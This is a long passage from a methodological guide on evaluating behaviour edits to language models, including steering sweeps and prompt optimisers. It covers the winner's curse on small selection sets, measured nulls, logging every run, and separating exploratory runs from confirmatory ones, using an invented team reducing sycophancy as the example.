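| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 13.2 | −0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 19.6 | 3.1 | 4.9 |

The final scores exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Using 16 times as many questions divides e by 4, which by the formula reduces the overstatement by a factor of between 4 (if the candidates hardly differ) and 16 (if they differ widely). The observed gaps shrank by factors of 4 to 13, within that range, although the formula describes a single choice and these loops made as many as 20 choices.

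The hypothesis that the gap shrinks with more questions did best. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four combinations and just missed significance on Banking77 (p = 0.058). The others did worse:

- A larger selection set should produce larger held-out gains. It did on TREC but not on GSM8K, where the difference was 1.6 ± 2.2 points.
- Greedy acceptance with 16 questions should make the model worse on Banking77. The exploratory runs had shown a loss of 5.4 points with three seeds. With eight new seeds the change was −0.6 ± 0.7, even though the selection scores had risen by 12.5 points.
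- Accepting a rewrite only if its shrunken gain is positive should beat greedy acceptance. It ended 2.1 ± 1.1 points lower.
- Choosing on one half of the selection set and confirming on the other should beat greedy acceptance. It ended 1.6 ± 1.2 points lower.

Hu and Tang list their departures from the plan. They wrote the analysis script ten minutes after launch, when 16 of the 336 runs had finished. After trying it on those 16, they changed it only to fix an error in saving the output. They also computed two pooled tests more simply than planned, which changed no conclusions, and restarted one run after a memory failure. A later check found 12 TREC questions that appeared word for word in both the held-out set and the pool used to draw the selection sets. Removing them hardly changed the results, and none of these issues could plausibly explain gaps of 13 to 20 points.

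With 16 selection questions, the overstatement grew from an average of 7.6 points over the first three rounds to 13.6 points over rounds 11 to 20. An unplanned analysis compared first-round acceptances with the selection model, using values of μ and s from separate runs. The average overstatement was 9.1 points, and the model predicted 9.0. The match was much poorer for individual combinations, such as 12.9 points against 7.0 on Banking77, so the model predicts the average overstatement better than it corrects any one result. It doesn't cover later rounds, because by then part of the current instruction's score already comes from luck on the same questions. A team that sweeps layers, then strengths, then prompt templates on one selection set faces a similar problem.

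### Why confirming did not improve the search

The select-then-confirm rule chose rewrites on one half of the selection set and confirmed them on the other, which with 16 questions left only 8 for each step. Hu and Tang were testing whether the loop ended with a better instruction, so the rule's failure to beat greedy acceptance is not necessarily evidence against confirming results on fresh data. Across the four combinations, select-then-confirm accepted 31 rewrites, of which 5 lowered held-out accuracy, while greedy acceptance took 69, of which 19 lowered it. Select-then-confirm accepted fewer harmful rewrites but also passed over useful ones.

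The confirming half also stopped being fresh after the first round, because the loop used the same 8 questions in every round. Under select-then-confirm, the final selection-set scores still exceeded held-out accuracy by 10 to 18 points. A different exploratory test drew new questions for every decision. With 16 questions, the average greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points, while select-then-confirm changed it by +0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. So the experiment casts doubt on splitting a small selection set to guide a long search, but not on measuring the final result on questions the search never used.

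### Two prompt optimisers

Hu and Tang tested two published tools that search for better instructions. GEPA rewrites an instruction by having a model review its failures, and returns the version that scores best on a validation set reused throughout the search. MIPROv2 proposes a fixed list of instructions and searches it. Hu and Tang ran both tools on instructions for Qwen3.5-4B, with five seeds. Each cell gives the gain on the validation set, then the gain on the 600 held-out questions.

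| Optimiser and task | 16 validation questions | 256 validation questions |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 / 19.2 | 15.9 / 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 / 1.2 | 2.9 / 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 / −0.9 | 1.0 / −0.4 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 / 5.8 | 12.1 / 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 / −1.6 | 2.5 / 0.1 |

The GEPA figures come from runs with the same budget of 1,000 scored answers, so a smaller validation set let GEPA try more instructions. The extra candidates and the noisier scores both increased the overstatement. However, GEPA's held-out gain was about as large with 16 questions as with 256, because the longer search made up for the noisier scores. A small validation set can therefore be reasonable for searching, provided its scores aren't reported as the result. GEPA's published gains are based on accuracy on separate test sets, so these overstatements don't apply to them.

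When an instruction is already good, luck can account for nearly all of the reported gain. Hu and Tang restarted GEPA from the best program of an earlier run. With 16 validation questions, the reported improvement was 25.0 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the held-out improvement was 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77. Most behaviour edits start from a model that already behaves fairly well, so they probably resemble this case more than the runs that started from an instruction such as "Classify the question."

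### What 64 fresh questions can correct

The last part of the study compared ways of reporting a loop's gain. In 151 runs with 16 selection questions, the true gain averaged 6.2 points. The gain measured on the selection set was too high by an average of 10.8 points, and its root-mean-square error, a measure of typical error size, was 15.5 points.

Shrinking each accepted gain with an h estimated from the loop's own scores removed nearly all the average bias and lowered the typical error to 10.7 points. But the shrunken gains for a single combination of model and task could still average 8.5 points too low or 5.8 too high, because the formula can't detect an error that all the candidates share.

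Scoring only the first and the current instruction on 64 unused questions removed the bias and reduced the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. This took 128 extra answers, two for each question, which was a tenth of the number the loop had used to score candidates. Using 128 questions instead reduced the error to 4.4 points. An error of 5.7 points is almost as large as the average true gain, so 64 questions can prevent a wildly inflated claim but can't establish a gain of a few points, which Hu and Tang estimate would take a few hundred questions.

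The same arithmetic applies to any kind of edit, but the numbers vary with the edit. A steering sweep may have a different spread of true gains, share of changed answers and correlation between settings, so this study doesn't justify subtracting 13 points from a steering result.

### Tuning a steering vector on five questions

Steering researchers sometimes choose settings on samples even smaller than 16. For *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) made vectors for 36 writing traits, such as rhyme or a formal tone, in two models. For each trait, they tried strengths from 1 to 5 at two layers and scored every combination on five randomly chosen questions. Among the combinations that produced coherent enough text, they kept the one that expressed the trait most strongly. They then tried strengths up to 0.5 above and below that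 combination's strength, in steps of 0.1, again picking the highest score and stopping early if a setting scored at least 90 out of 100.

Five questions are too few to distinguish strengths 0.1 apart. If the scores of single responses have a standard deviation of 20 points, the average of five has a standard error of 8.9 points. If all 11 strengths in the fine sweep worked equally well and their noise were independent, the best would appear 14 points better than the average one. Measuring the difference between two neighbouring strengths with a standard error of 1 point would require 800 questions for each. Stopping the search when a setting reaches 90 adds to the problem, because a setting can reach 90 by chance.

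How much this affects the published results depends on the data behind them:

- For the ranking of single traits, Subbiah and colleagues used the same kind of question and the same AI judge as for tuning, and call the result the "best case scenario". They don't report whether they left out the five tuning questions.
- For the comparison of ways to combine two vectors, they also stayed with the tuning setting.
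- For the tests of transfer to new tasks and of combining up to four vectors, they used separate tasks, 125 summaries and 100 emails, and a different scoring scale for the traits.

Many traits appeared less strongly on the separate tasks, which Subbiah and colleagues take as a sign that steering depends on context. Some of the drop could be the winner's curse, if the tuning scores were too high. The task and judge also changed, so it is impossible to say how much. This bias has less effect on their finding that some traits can't be steered well, because those traits scored poorly even under favourable conditions. But the tuning used only five questions, so it may have picked a poor strength for a trait that would have appeared at a better one.

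### Whether a smaller sweep solves the problem

Trying fewer settings reduces κ. Hundia and colleagues narrow the choice of layers without using any steered answers. For each layer they compute d′, the distance between the average activations of the two groups of training examples, measured along the steering vector and divided by the spread within the groups. Layers where the groups separate clearly tend to be good places to steer. Trying only the layer with the highest d′ takes 5 runs instead of 110, and trying the top three takes 15.

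In multiple choice, the top layer gave a median of 83% of the full sweep's improvement, and the best of the top three gave 97%. In free text, the top three gave medians of 90% to 100%, depending on how the vector was built. The method sometimes fell far short of the full sweep. For hallucination in Gemma 2 9B, the top three layers raised multiple-choice accuracy from 0.32 to 0.76, while the full sweep reached 0.96.

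Because d′ comes from the training examples, choosing a layer by it doesn't favour layers that were lucky on the selection set. The researchers still choose the strength by score on the selection set, and if they keep three layers, they choose among those layers the same way. If none of the settings worked and their noise were independent, going from 110 settings to 15 would lower the expected best gain by about a third, and going to 5 would more than halve it. This helps, but the size of the selection set matters more. In the table of useless settings, the best gain is larger with 5 settings on 50 questions (7.2 points) than with 40 settings on 200 questions (6.7 points).

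A team that tries fewer settings should therefore test each one on more questions. The invented team produced 8,000 steered answers. If it tried 5 settings instead of 40, the same number of answers would cover 1,600 questions per setting. The standard error would fall to 1.1 points, and the best of five useless settings would show a gain of only 1.3 points.

Hundia and colleagues wanted to save computing time, and they also guarded against the winner's curse by choosing settings on validation questions and reporting scores on separate test questions. This keeps the scores unbiased, but with only 50 test questions they are noisy. For sycophancy in Llama 3.1 8B, the setting chosen from the full sweep of 110 raised test accuracy from 0.86 to 0.88, a difference of one answer.

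### Measuring what a useless edit would score

The calculations so far assume that an edit with no effect has a true gain of zero and noise that follows a simple formula. A team can check this by running its whole procedure on something that can't work and recording the result, called a measured null.

*Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) considers a theoretical loop that tests 99 useless changes one after another and accepts each one that beats the best score so far. If the errors in the scores are independent and normally distributed, the loop accepts 4.2 changes on average. The measured gain is 2.51 times the standard deviation of the errors, but the average gain on fresh data is zero. The loop's log would look like steady progress. To measure the false gain directly, the paper recommends running the same loop with shuffled feedback or with changes that can't help.

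In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model's results appear to change when its weights have not been edited. They fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on its own answers and evaluated an untrained copy in the same way. With one answer per problem at temperature zero, the untrained copy appeared to learn 6 of 200 mathematics problems and lose 9. Most of these changes came from numerical differences between batches.

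The researchers then examined a popular measure of new ability, the share of previously unsolved problems that a model solves at least once in 128 attempts after training. The untrained copy solved 7 of 25 such problems, or 28%. Each of the seven was a single lucky answer, so requiring two correct answers reduced the null, the score obtained without training, to zero in that comparison. Over all 110 comparisons between evaluations of the untrained model, however, the null under this stricter requirement averaged 5.8%, more than the 4.8% that one self-trained model had scored. The researchers found that four evaluations of the untrained model were too few for a reliable null and that nine were enough.

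A measured null can also confirm an effect. On a set of 1,163 problems, Xu and colleagues found that self-training made the model fail 88 to 106 problems it had solved before. The untrained copy failed a median of 8, a difference too large for numerical noise to explain.

For a steering sweep, a team could shuffle which text in each training pair counts as sycophantic, build a vector at each layer from the shuffled pairs, run all 40 settings and record the best gain. Each null sweep like this requires another 8,000 steered answers, and the team would need more than one. A vector built from shuffled pairs may also have a real effect, since a strong push in any direction can damage the model's answers.

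The team can approximate this without generating new answers. For each question, it tosses a coin, and on heads it reverses the sign of x, the change in the verdict, for all 40 settings. It then recomputes the 40 gains and records the largest. Repeating this ten thousand times shows roughly how large the best gain would be if no setting worked, while preserving the correlations between settings. The share of repetitions in which the largest gain is at least 8 points replaces the 18% figure, which assumed independent noise. This method requires the verdict on every question for all 40 settings, so the team must have kept those records for more than the best setting.

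## Recording every run of a sweep

A team has to set up its records before a sweep starts, because it can't recover most of the details afterwards. A run record is a log entry that describes one run in enough detail for someone else to repeat and reanalyse it. Published papers rarely include that much. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues listed the details researchers should report about their experiments in *Show Your Work* (2019), including how they chose which settings to try. They checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 conference on language processing, and none reported everything on the list.

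### The procedure

1. Give each run its own identifier, such as a serial number or a random string. A name like "layer14_strength2" identifies a setting, so a second run of that setting would get the same name.
2. Write the full configuration to disk before the run starts. A crashed run then leaves a trace, and nobody can adjust the description after seeing the score.
3. Append the results as new entries and never replace old ones. To fix a mistake, add an entry that names the one it corrects.
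4. Keep runs that failed or that the team abandoned, each with a status and a reason.
5. Save the output for every question: the question's identifier, the full text of the answer and the verdict.

The fifth step takes little storage. The invented team's 8,000 steered answers and 200 unsteered ones, at about 200 words each, would take up roughly 10 megabytes.

### The fields and their uses

Each field in the record lets the team answer a question that may come up months later. Several fields are hashes, which are short strings computed from a file's contents. If the file changes, its hash changes too.

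| Field | Question it answers later |
|---|---|
| Model name and revision | Did the developer replace the weights under the same name? |
| Code commit (identifier of a saved version of the code) | Did a bug that we fixed later affect this run? |
| Hash of the vector or edited weights | Is this the same edit or a rebuilt one? |
| Contrast-data identifiers | Did any test question help to build the edit? |
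| Layer, strength and scaling | Which setting was this, and how many did we try? |
| Token positions | Did the edit act on the prompt, the answer or both? |
| Prompt template | Could a change of wording explain the gain? |
| Decoding settings | Did the temperature or the length limit differ between runs? |
| Seeds, and what each one controlled | Do three seeds mean three vectors, or one vector sampled three times? |
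| Inference engine, number format, batch size and hardware | Could rounding explain the difference? |
| Question identifiers and hashes | Can we pair the results, and are the fresh questions really fresh? |
| Judge version and prompt | Did the same judge mark both runs? |
| Side-effect scores | What else did the edit change, such as fluency? |
| Exploratory or confirmatory status | Did we fix the setting and the analysis before this run? |
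| Parent run | Which earlier result led us to try this? |

The invented team might record its best setting like this in JSON, a text format that pairs names with values. The hashes are shortened, and the model and judge are fictional.

```json
{
  "run_id": "syc-0027",
  "parent_run": "pilot-0003",
  "baseline_run": "syc-0000",
  "status": "finished",
  "purpose": "exploratory",
  "code_commit": "4be19c7",
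  "model": {"name": "example-7b-chat", "revision": "a91f03d"},
  "edit": {
    "kind": "steering vector", "sha256": "7c0e52",
    "contrast_data": "syc-pairs-v2, pairs 1-250",
    "layer": 14, "strength": -2.0, "scaling": "raw mean difference",
    "positions": "every token after the prompt"
  },
  "template_sha256": "e5d218",
  "decoding": {"temperature": 0, "max_tokens": 300},
  "seeds": {"choice_of_pairs": 7, "sampling": null},
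  "system": {"engine": "example-engine 2.1", "format": "BF16",
             "batch_size": 8, "hardware": "1 GPU, 80 GB"},
  "questions": {"set": "selection-v1", "sha256": "b83f6a", "n": 200},
  "judge": {"model": "example-judge-2", "prompt_sha256": "09ad4c"},
  "results": {"sycophantic": 104, "no_verdict": 0, "not_fluent": 3},
  "answers_file": "syc-0027_answers.jsonl"
}
```

The team records everything except the status, results and answers before the run starts. The sampling seed is null because the temperature is zero. The results are counts, with a separate count of answers that received no verdict, so readers don't have to guess what a percentage left out. The answers file is in JSONL format, with each question's JSON object on its own line.

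### Three calculations that need the answers

A team can't work out the paired standard error from a summary table of scores alone. The table would show 60% without the edit and 52% with it whether the edit improved 16 answers and worsened none, or improved 96 and worsened 80. The standard error would be 1.9 points in the first case and 6.6 points in the second, so the gain could be anywhere from 1.2 to 4.2 standard errors from zero. When the team matches the two answer files question by question, it finds that 28 answers improved and 12 got worse, which gives a standard error of 3.1 points.

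The team can also use the log to count the settings it tried, which a table of the best results may hide. Suppose the team ran the same 40 combinations of layer and strength with two earlier prompt templates, then dropped both, so it tried 120 settings in total. If the noise is independent across settings, the best of 120 useless settings would appear to gain about 8 points on average, the whole claimed gain.

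The third calculation is a rescore. If the team discovers that its judge has been marking polite disagreement as agreement, it can correct the judge's prompt and run the judge again on the saved answers.

| | Sycophantic answers, first judge | Gain | Sycophantic answers, corrected judge | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 120 | | 117 | |
| Best setting | 104 | 8 points | 99 | 9 points |
| Runner-up | 106 | 7 points | 95 | 11 points |

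In this example, the runner-up wins under the corrected judge. The team would have missed this if it had rescored only the original winner, so it needs new verdicts on all 8,200 answers. That takes 8,200 calls to the judge but no new answers from the steered model. If the team had saved only the verdicts, it would have to repeat the sweep.

### One model with two scores on the same test

In a well-known case from 2023, a public leaderboard gave Meta's language model LLaMA 65B a far lower score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, than Meta's paper had reported. In *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, Hugging Face, which ran the leaderboard, traces the difference to the evaluation software. It tested eight models with three programs: the original MMLU code, Stanford's HELM and EleutherAI's LM Evaluation Harness.

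| Model | Original code | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 26.2 | 25.6 | 33.3 |

The prompts differed slightly. The Harness left out the line naming the subject and added the word "Choices". The scoring differed more. The original code took the most probable of the letters A to D. HELM took the most probable next token from the model's whole vocabulary, so a model got no credit if that token was some other word. The Harness compared the probabilities of the full answers, including both the letter and the text after it.

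No fixed correction converts one score into another. LLaMA 65B scored 15 points lower on the Harness than on HELM, but GPT-NeoX 20B scored 8 points higher, and the Harness put Falcon 40B ahead of LLaMA 65B. The program's name doesn't identify the scoring method either, because contributors to the Harness changed its MMLU scoring to match the original code while Hugging Face was investigating. Harness results from before and after that change aren't comparable. Hugging Face gave the commits of the Harness and HELM versions it had used, so readers can tell which method produced each number.

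A team testing a behaviour edit should therefore do its own run of the unedited model, with the same code it uses for the edited one. If the invented team took its 60% baseline from someone else's paper, a difference in scoring could easily shift the result by more than the 8-point gain.

### Every Eval Ever

Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, propose a common format for evaluation results and a public database to hold them. By May 2026 the database contained more than 200,000 results covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, which had arrived in 31 different formats. Each record describes one evaluation run in five blocks:

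- Source: who produced the result, whether it comes from a publication or a direct run, and whether the evaluator also developed the model.
- Model: its identifier, and the online service or local software that ran it.
- Configuration: settings such as temperature, number of samples and stop sequences.
- Results: each score, with its type and range, whether lower is better, and its uncertainty if known.
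- Per-question data: an optional link to a separate file of prompts, answers, reference answers and scores.

The answers are in a separate JSONL file that has the same identifier as the main record. The main record stores the file's location, number of rows and checksum, a hash used to check whether the file has changed. Researchers can search the short main records without loading every answer.

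If a contributor doesn't know a value, the format calls for leaving the field out and recording that it is missing, rather than filling in a likely value. This makes the many gaps visible. Averaged over the 31 formats, only 23% of records give the temperature and 30% give the number of test questions. In 98% of all rows, the service that ran the model is missing or marked as unknown.

Nobody may edit a record once the database has accepted it, because other people's analyses may depend on it. To correct a record, a contributor adds a new one, and a field in the old record points to it. A retracted record stays in the database with a flag and a brief reason. Batzner and colleagues describe these rules as a proposal, because they had not yet been tested in a dispute.

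Batzner and colleagues provide converters for the logs of HELM, the Harness and Inspect (an evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, AISI), so contributors don't have to write the records by hand. Each converter produces the main record, and the per-question file if the log contains the answers. In this format, LLaMA 65B's scores of 63.7 and 48.8 are both valid records, and they differ in the field for the evaluation software.

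### What per-question records revealed in old results

Batzner and colleagues used these records to compare published HELM results with their own reruns. They tested three models on 14 benchmarks and matched the questions by a hash of the prompt and the correct answer. They could compare scores question by question in 39 of the 42 model-benchmark combinations. Their explanations for the disagreements show which fields matter.

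The three combinations that failed all involved Entity-Matching, a test of whether two product listings describe the same product. Both versions had 1,000 questions with the same 1,000 identifiers, but no question's content matched. HELM draws questions at random with a fixed seed, then numbers them by position. An update to pandas, a data-processing library, had changed the order of the rows, so the same seed drew different questions. A team that matched its results by identifier would be comparing answers to unrelated questions without any warning. Matching by a hash of each question's text prevents this. For edits to a model's instructions, the team should hash only the question, because the full prompt changes with the edit.

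On a reasoning test, the published answers from Pythia 6.9B were all empty and scored zero. The model had produced text, but each answer began with a line break, which HELM treated as the signal to stop, so it cut the rest. In the rerun, the answers weren't empty and some were correct. Without the saved answers, the zeros would have looked like a lack of ability.

On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of scores matched for each model. Here the disagreement is probably just sampling noise, because the test uses a temperature of 1. If a model gets a question right with probability p, two independent runs agree on it with probability

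p² + (1 − p)²

With p = 0.04 for every question, the formula gives 92% agreement. The comparison was slightly uneven, since the published files kept one answer per question and the rerun kept five. The formula also gives the agreement to expect from a behaviour test. If a model gave a sycophantic answer to every question with probability 0.6, two runs would agree on only 52% of the questions, although both would show a rate of about 60%.

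Some small differences remained that Batzner and colleagues couldn't explain, because the old records lacked details about the software and hardware.

### Where a behaviour edit fits in the format

Version 0.2.2 of the format has named fields for the model, the evaluation software, the temperature and the judge, but none for an edit to the model. The layer, strength, vector hash, contrast data and parent run would have to go in free-form "additional details". The automatic check would then pass a record with no layer, and a search for "strength" would miss records that use "coefficient".

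A sweep also produces many records that look alike. The readable identifier combines the benchmark, the model and the record's creation time, so the identifiers for the invented team's 40 settings would differ only in the time. The check warns of likely duplicates when records share a model, benchmark, metric and evaluator, as all records in a sweep do, but it doesn't reject them. EvalEval's *Review summary*, a list of comments on the format from July 2026, contains an unresolved discussion of this problem. One reviewer asked whether runs with different hyperparameters should share an identifier. Another replied that the time makes each one unique, but that there is no good readable way to mark slightly different parameters.

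A team can still use the format for publication if it stores its full record in the free-form fields and gives the edited model a distinct name for each setting. During the sweep, the team needs a log with dedicated fields for the edit.

### JSONL files, Inspect and MLflow

JSONL files are the simplest choice. A script adds one line when a run starts and another when it ends, and writes the answers to a second file. The team can choose its own field names and read the files with any programming language. But nothing checks the entries, and if the script has no code for handling a crash, the file will contain a start line with no explanation of the failure.

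Inspect records more automatically. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, it writes a log for every task, including tasks that fail or that the user interrupts. The log contains the configuration, a status, and every question with its answer and score. Retrying a failed task creates a new log and leaves the old one unchanged. Inspect also has a function for editing scores, which suits the rescore described above. The log keeps the original and new scores and records who made the change and why, and Inspect recalculates the totals. A single command extracts the configuration from a log so that another person can repeat the run.

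Inspect's standard fields describe an evaluation, so the team has to add the details of the edit, for example in the metadata field. The team should also give every question an explicit identifier. Otherwise, Inspect numbers the questions in order, and UK AISI warns that Inspect can't match them correctly on a retry if the dataset has been shuffled.

An experiment tracker is better suited to comparing many runs. In MLflow, an experiment groups the runs for one task, and the team's script calls functions to log parameters and metrics. Each run also has start and end times and can have output files attached, according to the MLflow documentation. The invented team could make its sweep one experiment with 40 runs, log the layer and strength as parameters and the gain as a metric, and attach the answers. MLflow can then sort the runs by layer or gain. However, it handles an attached file as a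 single object, so the team still needs a separate script to compute the paired error and rescore the answers.

A team could also combine the tools, using Inspect or JSONL for the answers and MLflow for the overview, as long as both use the same run identifier.

### The best score as a function of the number of trials

With a complete log, a team can show how its best score depends on how many settings it tried. Dodge and colleagues proposed plotting the best score a researcher could expect after trying n randomly chosen settings, against n.

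In one of their examples, they tried 50 random settings for each of two sentence sentiment classifiers, logistic regression (a simple statistical model) and a neural network. Logistic regression had the higher expected best score with fewer than 10 trials, but the neural network overtook it with more. If a paper reported only the best score from the 50 trials, the neural network would look better, which would mislead a reader with time for only five.

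The curve needs no extra runs. Sort the B observed scores from lowest to highest, v₁ to v_B. The expected best of n trials is then

Σ vᵢ × [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ]

The term in brackets is the probability that vᵢ is the highest of n scores drawn at random, with replacement, from the list. Suppose five settings gave gains of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 points. For n = 2, these probabilities are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, and the expected best gain is about 4.5 points.

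Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that this estimate is too low on average for any n above 1. The same score can be drawn more than once, so some draws contain fewer than n different settings. They proposed averaging the best score over every group of n different settings, which removes the bias. In the example this gives 4.9 points for n = 2. The gap between the two estimates widens as n approaches B. For n = 5 the original formula gives 6.5 points, although the best of the five scores is 8.

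The bias can reverse a comparison. In a simulation based on real results from two neural networks, with 25 trials each, the original formula on average ranked the worse network first for n from 20 to 25. Tang and colleagues also tested confidence intervals made by bootstrapping, or recalculating the estimate on random resamples of the same scores. With 50 trials, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time by n = 20.

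Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021) replied in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, accepting that their formula is biased but arguing that bias is only part of the error. In their simulations, the unbiased estimate varied most from sample to sample, and the original was closer to the truth on average. They also drew 15 to 30 results at random from 100 real trials of each of two classifiers. Comparing the classifiers by the unbiased estimate led to the wrong choice more often, so they recommend the original formula. They made this comparison at n = B, where the unbiased estimate is the highest observed score, so the result is also evidence against the usual practice of comparing two methods by their best scores.

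For a steering sweep, the choice of formula matters less than how the settings are chosen. Both formulas assume that the researcher picks settings at random, but most sweeps cover a fixed grid of layers and strengths. For a grid, the unbiased formula still gives the average best score over all ways of choosing n of the 40 settings, but it can't predict results for settings outside the grid.

The curve also uses scores from the selection set, so the winner's curse inflates it, and it would rise even if all 40 settings were useless. A rising curve therefore shows only how much searching went into a score, and is not evidence that a longer search finds better edits.

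### How records fail

Files often overwrite one another because two runs have the same name. EvalEval reports that in Every Eval Ever, two parts of a science benchmark, arc_easy and arc_challenge, once produced files with the same supposedly unique name. The simplest protection is a script that stops if the file already exists. UK AISI's *inspect ai.log* describes an option for logs in Amazon's cloud storage that saves a log only if nobody has changed the stored copy in the meantime.

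A silent default is a value that software fills in without telling the user. Pythia's empty answers appear to have come from one. Nobody had specified where the model should run, so that version of HELM sent the requests to an outside company's service. Batzner and colleagues had to go through old files and source code to find this out. Their own converter for the Harness also has a risky default. If an answer has no numerical score, the converter records a zero and marks the answer as incorrect.

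Such a default can create a false gain in a behaviour test. Suppose an edit has no effect on sycophancy but makes 10 of the 200 answers so long that the judge fails to return a verdict. If the script marks all 10 as not sycophantic when about six of them are, the edit appears to reduce sycophancy by 3 percentage points. The script should record "no verdict" instead. It should also save the configuration after the software has filled in its defaults, since the version the researcher typed doesn't contain them.

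Researchers also delete runs that look broken. Some are, but people look harder for faults in a disappointing run than in a good one, so deleting runs after seeing their scores tends to remove more unlucky runs than lucky ones. It also makes the sweep look smaller than it was. UK AISI's *Log Dataframes* includes an example that loads only successful logs, which is sensible for calculating average scores but not for counting the settings tried. Runs in which strong steering produced gibberish should stay in the log because they show where the edit stops working.

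No software records everything that people learn from the data. A researcher may read 20 answers, notice that the model hedges, and rewrite the template. A colleague may mention that layer 14 worked on a similar model. Someone may score a few fresh questions in a temporary notebook and close it without saving. The team should note these events by hand because they can influence the next run, and include the date and the runs they led to. The notes depend on people's honesty and memory. If the fresh questions are in the same folder as the selection set, the team can't show later that nobody opened them. If the team keeps them in a separate place that logs each access, it can at least show who opened them and when.

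## Separating exploratory runs from confirmatory runs

The invented team ran its sweep carefully and kept every answer, but all 40 runs were exploratory. In an exploratory run, the result may change what the team tries next. A run is confirmatory if the team fixed the setting, data, measure and analysis before starting it. The distinction doesn't depend on how careful the team is, so even a meticulous sweep with a million answers is exploratory if the team will use the results to pick a setting.

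*On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields* (Lange, Wilcke and colleagues, 2025) applies the same distinction to studies of statistical methods. Researchers who are exploring stay free to change course so that they don't miss anything that might work, while those who want to confirm a result give up that freedom to weed out false positives. A significance test doesn't make a study confirmatory. The invented team's 8-point gain would pass an ordinary one, but the team found that gain by picking the best of 40 settings.

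### Dividing the data

To confirm its result, a team needs three sets of questions: a building set for making the edit, a selection set for choosing the setting, and a confirmation set of fresh data.

1. Divide the questions before making the first vector.
2. Explore freely on the building and selection sets. The team can try new layers, rewrite the template, read the answers and change its mind as often as it likes.
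3. Choose one setting and freeze it. Record the hashes of the vector, the template and the judge prompt, and the commit of the code, including the script that will compute the final result.
4. Write a plan and deposit a copy with a service that dates it, such as the Open Science Framework.
5. Run the unedited and the edited model on the confirmation set once.
6. Report the result, whatever it is, with any departures from the plan.

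The team should rehearse the whole script on the selection set, where a bug does no harm. If the team finds a bug after the confirmatory run, it can fix the bug and rerun the script, but it has to report both results. Once the team has seen scores on the confirmation set, those questions are no longer fresh, so it can use them to look for a better setting but not to confirm one.

### A plan for the sycophancy edit

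A plan restricts the team only if it settles every choice that could change the verdict. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) lists questions for such plans in natural language processing (NLP). The questions for an experiment cover the hypotheses, the measure, the parameter settings, the division of the data and the analysis. The questions for a reproduction also cover what would count as success or failure, and the margin of error. The list by Lange and colleagues adds backup plans for common problems and a statement of what the researchers already know about the data.

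The invented team might write this plan:

| Item | Plan of 12 May 2026, before anyone opened the confirmation set |
|---|---|
| Setting | Layer 14, strength −2.0, vector 7c0e52, template e5d218, code 4be19c7 |
| Measure | Percentage of answers marked sycophantic by the judge (prompt 09ad4c), without the edit minus with it |
| Smallest gain that matters | 4 points |
| Sample size | 1,000 unrelated questions, answered once by each model |
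| Seeds | None, because the temperature is zero. The result covers this vector and not rebuilt ones |
| Exclusions | Drop a question from both runs if either answer gets no verdict. If this removes more than 20 questions, the result is "unconfirmed" |
| Side-effect limits | At most 30 answers fail the fluency check, and accuracy on 1,000 factual questions falls by no more than 2 points |
| Analysis | Net gain with its paired standard error and 95% interval |
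| Failure | The whole interval is below 4 points, or the edit breaks a side-effect limit |
| Success | No failure, and the whole interval is above zero |
| Any other result | Unconfirmed |

The team can work out beforehand how often this plan would give each verdict. If a fifth of the answers change, as in the sweep, 1,000 questions give a standard error of 1.4 points. Leaving exclusions and side effects aside, the approximate chances are:

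| True gain | Success | Unconfirmed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2.5% | 17% | 81% |
| 2.4 points | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 4 points | 81% | 17% | 2.5% |

The middle row uses the shrunken estimate of the winner's true gain. If that estimate is right, the plan is as likely to be inconclusive as to succeed, so the team may want to add more test questions before it starts.

### How information leaks into the confirmation set

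Fresh questions can be compromised even if nobody opens the file, for example if they include near-copies of selection questions, such as paraphrases or the same question with its answers in a different order. The winning setting's luck on the selection questions then partly recurs on their copies. If every confirmation question has a copy in the selection set, and the noise on the two copies has a correlation of 0.5, half of the overstatement carries over. In the earlier example, that would be 2.8 of the 5.6 points, which would look like a confirmed gain. The team can prevent this by assigning each family of near-copies to a single set, as Cho and colleagues did with their paraphrases.

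Questions written from one template cause a similar problem. In many sycophancy tests, a fictional user gives a name and a profession and then states an opinion. A steering vector might reduce sycophancy on questions worded this way but have little effect on others. If the team divides the questions at random, the same template appears in all three sets, and the confirmatory run can't show whether the effect extends beyond it. The team can either limit its claim to that template or reserve whole templates for the confirmation set.

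Drawing a new random split doesn't make used questions fresh again. If a team randomly splits the same 300 questions in half twice, the second test half will contain about 75 questions from the first tuning half.

Correcting the judge prompt after a disappointing confirmatory run can also bias the results. The correction may be right, but the team might not have looked for a fault after a good run. The team should therefore settle the judge prompt on the selection set. If it finds a fault later, it should report the verdicts from the original prompt first and label the corrected ones as exploratory.

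Finally, researchers might build the steering vector from the same questions they test it on. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied how Google's Gemma 3 4B treats gains and losses that are still open compared with ones already settled, a distinction that affects how much risk people take. For their main tests, they built a direction from only the 756 training pairs. It separated the two kinds of text in held-out pairs, but steering along it didn't reliably change the model's bets.

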